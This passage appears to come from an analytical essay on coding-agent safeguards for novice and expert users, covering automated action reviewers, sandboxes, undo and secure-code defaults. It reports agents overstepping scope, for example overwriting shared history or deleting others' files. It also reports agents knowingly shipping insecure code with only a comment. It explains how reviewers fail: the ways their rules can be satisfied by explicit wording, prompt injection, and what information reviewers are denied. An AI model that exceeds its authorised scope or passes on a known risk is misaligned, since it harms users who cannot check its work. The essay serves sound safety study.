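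However, many of the choices it was learning to copy were bad. In the study, 97.0% of participants shared data that the task didn't need at least once. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary, people shared it about 78% of the time, despite a warning that the assistant might ask for too much. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would share the same data, but faster and without giving the person a chance to stop and think. People who said they were more familiar with AI also tended to share more, so trusting users who call themselves experienced wouldn't obviously help.

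It isn't clear that agents learn much about individuals. Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, used 206 real coding sessions from 13 developers. A model turned part of each developer's history into written guidance for the agent, and the researchers then replayed other sessions with a simulated developer. In their main comparison, guidance from the developer's own history raised the task-completion score by 2.4 points out of 100, which wasn't statistically significant. Guidance pooled from all the developers raised it by a statistically significant 3.1 points. Guidance from a randomly chosen other developer did about as well as the developer's own.

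The study measured finished work rather than safety, and most of the developers can't have had many sessions to learn from. Personal guidance helped more when the history contained several sessions related to the new task. A new user has no such history, and the florist may only build one website.

### Asking people how much they know

The agent could instead ask, "How much programming experience do you have?" Li and colleagues did something similar with a business-software assistant, tailoring its replies to the role and experience people reported. The 13 people in the final analysis then took timed exams with the assistant's help.

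In one respect, asking worked much better than guessing from users' writing would have. The novices' questions looked more expert than the experts' questions. They were about twice as long and contained more technical terms, and a language model rated them higher for expertise. This was because the novices often copied the wording of the exam, even though they had been told not to. An agent that relied on their writing would have given the novices short answers full of jargon.

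The benefits of the fitted replies were modest. Average scores on the questions where people used the assistant rose from 49% to 56% for novices and from 68% to 74% for experts, but fell from 56% to 51% for the people in between. With only four or five people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. Participants also found the fitted assistant slightly more mentally demanding, probably because novices got longer answers under a time limit. When four of the novices later compared replies without a time limit, they preferred the fitted ones about 80% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that users should be able to adjust the replies themselves, for instance with a switch for length.

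Self-reports can be unreliable because people misjudge themselves. Some of Fawzy's respondents changed their answers within a month, and the AI users in Perry's experiment were overconfident about their code. Experienced developers can misjudge themselves too. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Becker et al. in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced developers working on familiar code, while the developers believed the tools had sped them up. None of these studies measured how well people judge their own ability to spot a dangerous command, which is the judgment the agent would be relying on.

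"How experienced are you?" is also too broad a question. The accountant with the bank key could honestly answer "very", thinking of accounting. Asking about role has the same problem, since Li and colleagues had to assume that everyone with the same job and a similar amount of experience knew the same things.

Whether the agent should take a user's answer at face value depends on how it will use the answer. It can safely ask the florist, "Would you like me to explain database steps in plain words?", because a wrong answer wastes only a little reading time and the florist can change it as soon as a message makes no sense. Asking "Do you need me to check with you before I delete things?" is not safe, because a florist who thinks anything deleted can be restored from a recycle bin will say no, and will discover the mistake only after the customer list is gone.

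## Would the same safeguards for everyone work better?

A florist who mistakenly thinks deleted records go to a recycle bin will mislead the agent whether it asks about their experience, learns from their clicks or lets them write the rules. The rival proposal is to ignore the user's expertise and base the level of caution on whether the action can be undone, whom it affects and whether the user asked for it. Under this proposal, emptying a temporary file needs no safeguard, while deleting the only copy of a customer list needs a strong one, whether the request comes from a florist or a database engineer.

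Claude Code's automated review works roughly like this, and Anthropic has published both its rules and some results.

### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Many actions never reach the reviewing model. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can check them through version control. A few catastrophic commands, such as deleting the user's home folder, normally don't go to the reviewer either. In a terminal, Claude Code instead asks the user directly, and refuses to run the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Most other shell commands and network requests go to the reviewer.

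The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also hides what the actions returned, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. The drawback is that if the florist says "clear out the old customer table" and the agent deletes `customers_v1`, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in the database or guessed it.

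A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks what the first one blocked. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%.

Under Anthropic's configuration guide, hard blocks, such as the one on sending secrets to an outside destination, apply whatever the user says. Soft blocks cover other destructive actions, and either an exception in the settings or a sufficiently specific request can lift them.

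Users can also add a block by typing something like "don't deploy until I've looked", which the florist could easily do. But the reviewer doesn't store the instruction as a rule. It rereads the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses the history of a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a written deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

When automated review blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. If repeated blocks bring back the permission prompts, automated review resumes once the user approves the action.

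An organisation can tell the reviewer about its cloud provider, its trusted code repositories and where it keeps sensitive data. No entry in the guide describes how much the user knows.

### Results in real use

Anthropic compared automated review with manual approval in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, with deleting rows from a live database scoring 7. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

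Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The rate was lower under automated review at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is consistent with the experiment in which automated review stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

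But users chose their own mode, so this wasn't a randomised test. Anthropic had advised against relying on automated review for high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed that advice did their riskiest work under manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. People may also give the agent longer jobs under automated review, with more chances for something to go wrong, which would make automated review look worse than it is.

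The result is also weaker evidence than it first appears because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number flagged in each mode. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 reviewed ones, and each mode had 63 harmful sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the number of harmful sessions was the same.

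Anthropic also tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real cases of overreach by Claude Code, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history.

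Automated review interrupts people much less than manual approval does. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures count different things, so we can't calculate the exact improvement, but interrupting about 7% of chats is a small burden.

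OpenAI's figures are lower still. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the feature with 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so it stopped for the user three times, compared with the 720 times manual approval would have required.

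Most of these users presumably know how to program, so a uniform safeguard needn't annoy experts much. But neither company breaks its results down by expertise, so we don't know how well review protects novices.

### Vague requests

Review works less well when the request doesn't say what is off limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say to delete only their own.

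When the agents proposed actions outside the intended scope, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of them, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions. There was no statistically significant evidence that they could distinguish permitted actions from out-of-scope ones.

These miss rates are much higher than Anthropic's 17%, probably because the commands didn't look dangerous. Deleting a file, for example, is fine if it belongs to the user. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so the reviewers couldn't have known it. Stronger reviewer models didn't reliably help.

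The researchers got much better results when they added one statement to each request saying which environment, whose items and which part of the system the agent could touch. When the reviewers judged the same actions again with this statement, their miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents had the statement from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

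An engineer can supply such a statement by typing "only tables I created, and only in the test database", but the florist may not know there is a test database. The reviewer applies the same rules to both, but it protects the engineer better because the engineer can state those limits. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents ask when the scope is unclear, but they didn't measure how often that would interrupt people.

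The three tests can also conflict. Even when the scope was stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. In 15 of those cases, its reasons mentioned that the action was small, contained or reversible. That reasoning is tolerable for an edit to a draft, but bad if the reviewer is wrong about whether the action can be undone.

### Secure code by default

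Automated review mostly checks commands, so the agent also needs to write secure code. Deng and colleagues tested what makes that more likely. They took 70 vulnerabilities from their audit, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent build the same feature again. They ran each of eight set-ups three times per vulnerability, 1,680 runs in total, and checked by hand whether the flaw came back.

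The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Every other set-up changed one thing:

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions installed | 11.9% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 22.9% |
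| Request adds "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |

The two best set-ups cut the rate by more than half, and neither depends on who the user is. A company could build either into its agent, and the florist would benefit without having heard of access control. Both worked especially well for rules that users don't think to mention. Flaws involving those rules came back in 24.2% of baseline runs, compared with 6.1% when the request asked for production-ready code and 9.1% with the security instructions.

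Deng and colleagues think the detailed requests did worst because the agent followed the technical instructions too literally and used less of its own judgment about security. This is a reason against relaxing an agent's defaults for people who sound like experts.

Even 11% is not low, because the vulnerable applications in the audit had a median of six flaws each. If each of the six had an independent 11% chance of coming back, about half of such applications would end up with at least one flaw, compared with about 83% at a 25.7% chance. Real flaws aren't independent, so these are only rough estimates.

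In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. An engineer might act on a comment in the code, but the florist will probably never see it. Deng and colleagues recommend that the agent not be allowed to finish while a known risk is unresolved, which would protect both users.

Getting secure code by default is probably only a small inconvenience for an expert. The agent may take slightly longer to add a check on who can open the customer page, but the engineer would have wanted that check anyway and doesn't have to approve anything. The main exception is a throwaway prototype with invented data, where the engineer can tell the agent to leave out the login.

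### Sandboxes, backups and undo

When Anthropic introduced automated review in March, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections are unpredictable by nature. Willison's main concern was prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page take over the agent. Willison instead wants a sandbox that is on by default and restricts files and network connections the same way every time.

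The companies largely accept the point about unpredictability. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the feature is "not a deterministic security guarantee". At Cursor, Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that the reviewer allowed on six runs and blocked on four. They took these cases as a sign that the rules were unclear and tightened the rules.

A sandbox is predictable, but it only controls what a command can reach. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved sites. This would stop the agent from deleting the florist's family photos, which are elsewhere on the computer, but it would not protect a customer database inside the project folder.

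Review and sandboxes therefore cover different failures. Codex uses both, running commands in a sandbox and sending the reviewer requests to go outside it. Willison's objection is a good reason not to rely on review alone, but a sandbox can't determine whether the florist wanted a particular table deleted.

The florist may not have a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and according to Anthropic, Windows users need a Linux layer, a container or a virtual machine to use one. Anthropic's sandbox guide says that if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally shows a warning and runs commands without it. An engineer will probably know how to get the sandbox working.

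Undo is particularly useful for novices because they don't have to recognise a bad command before it runs. Jason Lemkin got his records back through Replit's rollback feature, and could have done so without understanding the command that deleted them. Version control lets users restore code in much the same way. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks what would be lost and shows this to the reviewer.

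However, Claude Code skips the review of ordinary edits on the assumption that version control can reverse them. That is usually true for an engineer. The florist's folder may not be under version control, so the same default can leave the florist less protected. The agent could fix this by setting up version control in any project that lacks it, which takes seconds and wouldn't affect most engineers.

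Version control usually doesn't cover a live database, so the agent should also copy the data before deleting any of it. The copy has to be somewhere the same command can't delete it, because backups can be lost too, as Grigorev's automatic backups were when the course database was deleted. Copying 2,300 customer records takes almost no time, but copying a large company's database could take hours. A deletion meant to erase personal data also shouldn't leave a copy. The agent can allow for both exceptions without judging the user's expertise.

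Some mistakes can't be undone. The florist can't recall an email sent to 2,300 people or take back addresses that strangers have already downloaded. Safeguards have to stop such actions before they run, which again raises the question of whether the user really wanted them.

### When a novice asks for the disaster

Suppose the florist asks a chatbot how to tidy up the database and pastes its answer into the coding agent: "Permanently delete the table customers_old on the production server. No backup needed." The florist doesn't know that the order page still looks up delivery addresses in that table.

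This request explicitly names the action, the table and the server, so it could lift a soft block under Claude Code's rules. OpenAI's reviewer also approves some risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them, including high-risk actions with a "sufficient level of user authorization". In both products, the reviewer could follow its rules and still let the florist break the shop's website.

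*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a user's own words can affect what an agent is allowed to do. In simulated office and banking tasks, Claude Code's auto mode allowed every action the researchers presented when the instruction came from the user's message. This was a side check in a larger study and didn't involve software development, so it doesn't give an approval rate for coding requests.

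Anthropic's comparison of real sessions doesn't measure how common the problem is either, because it counted only harm that users hadn't explicitly asked for. The florist's deletion wouldn't appear in the 2.4% or the 6.3%. An agent could score very well on this measure while carrying out every misinformed request it received.

Secure defaults may not help if the user asks for something insecure. In Deng's experiment, asking for production-ready code worked well against missing rules. But when the original instructions were insecure, the flaw came back in 3 of 12 runs with that request, compared with 1 of 12 at baseline and none with the security instructions installed. Twelve runs are too few to rank the set-ups, but an agent may well add rules the florist left out and still follow the florist's insecure instructions.

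Now suppose the engineer types the same two sentences after moving the order page to a new table and copying the old table to another server. The command, the words and the apparent stakes are the same, so the three tests produce the same result for both people. Blocking the request protects the florist but stops the engineer from doing a routine job.

Giving less weight to explicit requests would be a crude fix. Anthropic tried a version of its reviewer that was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages. That version missed fewer dangerous actions than the others, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

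Checking what else uses the table closes part of the gap, and it also helps an engineer who has forgotten about the order page.

The agent can't tell from the project what the user believes. The engineer who writes "no backup needed" means that a copy exists. The florist may be repeating the chatbot's wording, or may assume that the web host keeps copies of everything. The agent needs to know which is the case before it deletes the table, and a rating of the user's general expertise would be only a rough clue. It could ask both of them, "Where is the other copy?" The engineer can name the server in a few seconds. If the florist answers, "Doesn't the website keep one?", the agent learns that "no backup needed" was a mistake.

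Knowing the user's expertise also matters when the reviewer hands a decision back to the user. After several blocks, Claude Code may offer to draft a description of the user's trusted systems, which the user accepts or discards as a whole. An engineer can spot an entry that is too permissive and correct it in the settings afterwards. The florist has little basis for judging the same draft, except that accepting it should mean fewer blocks.
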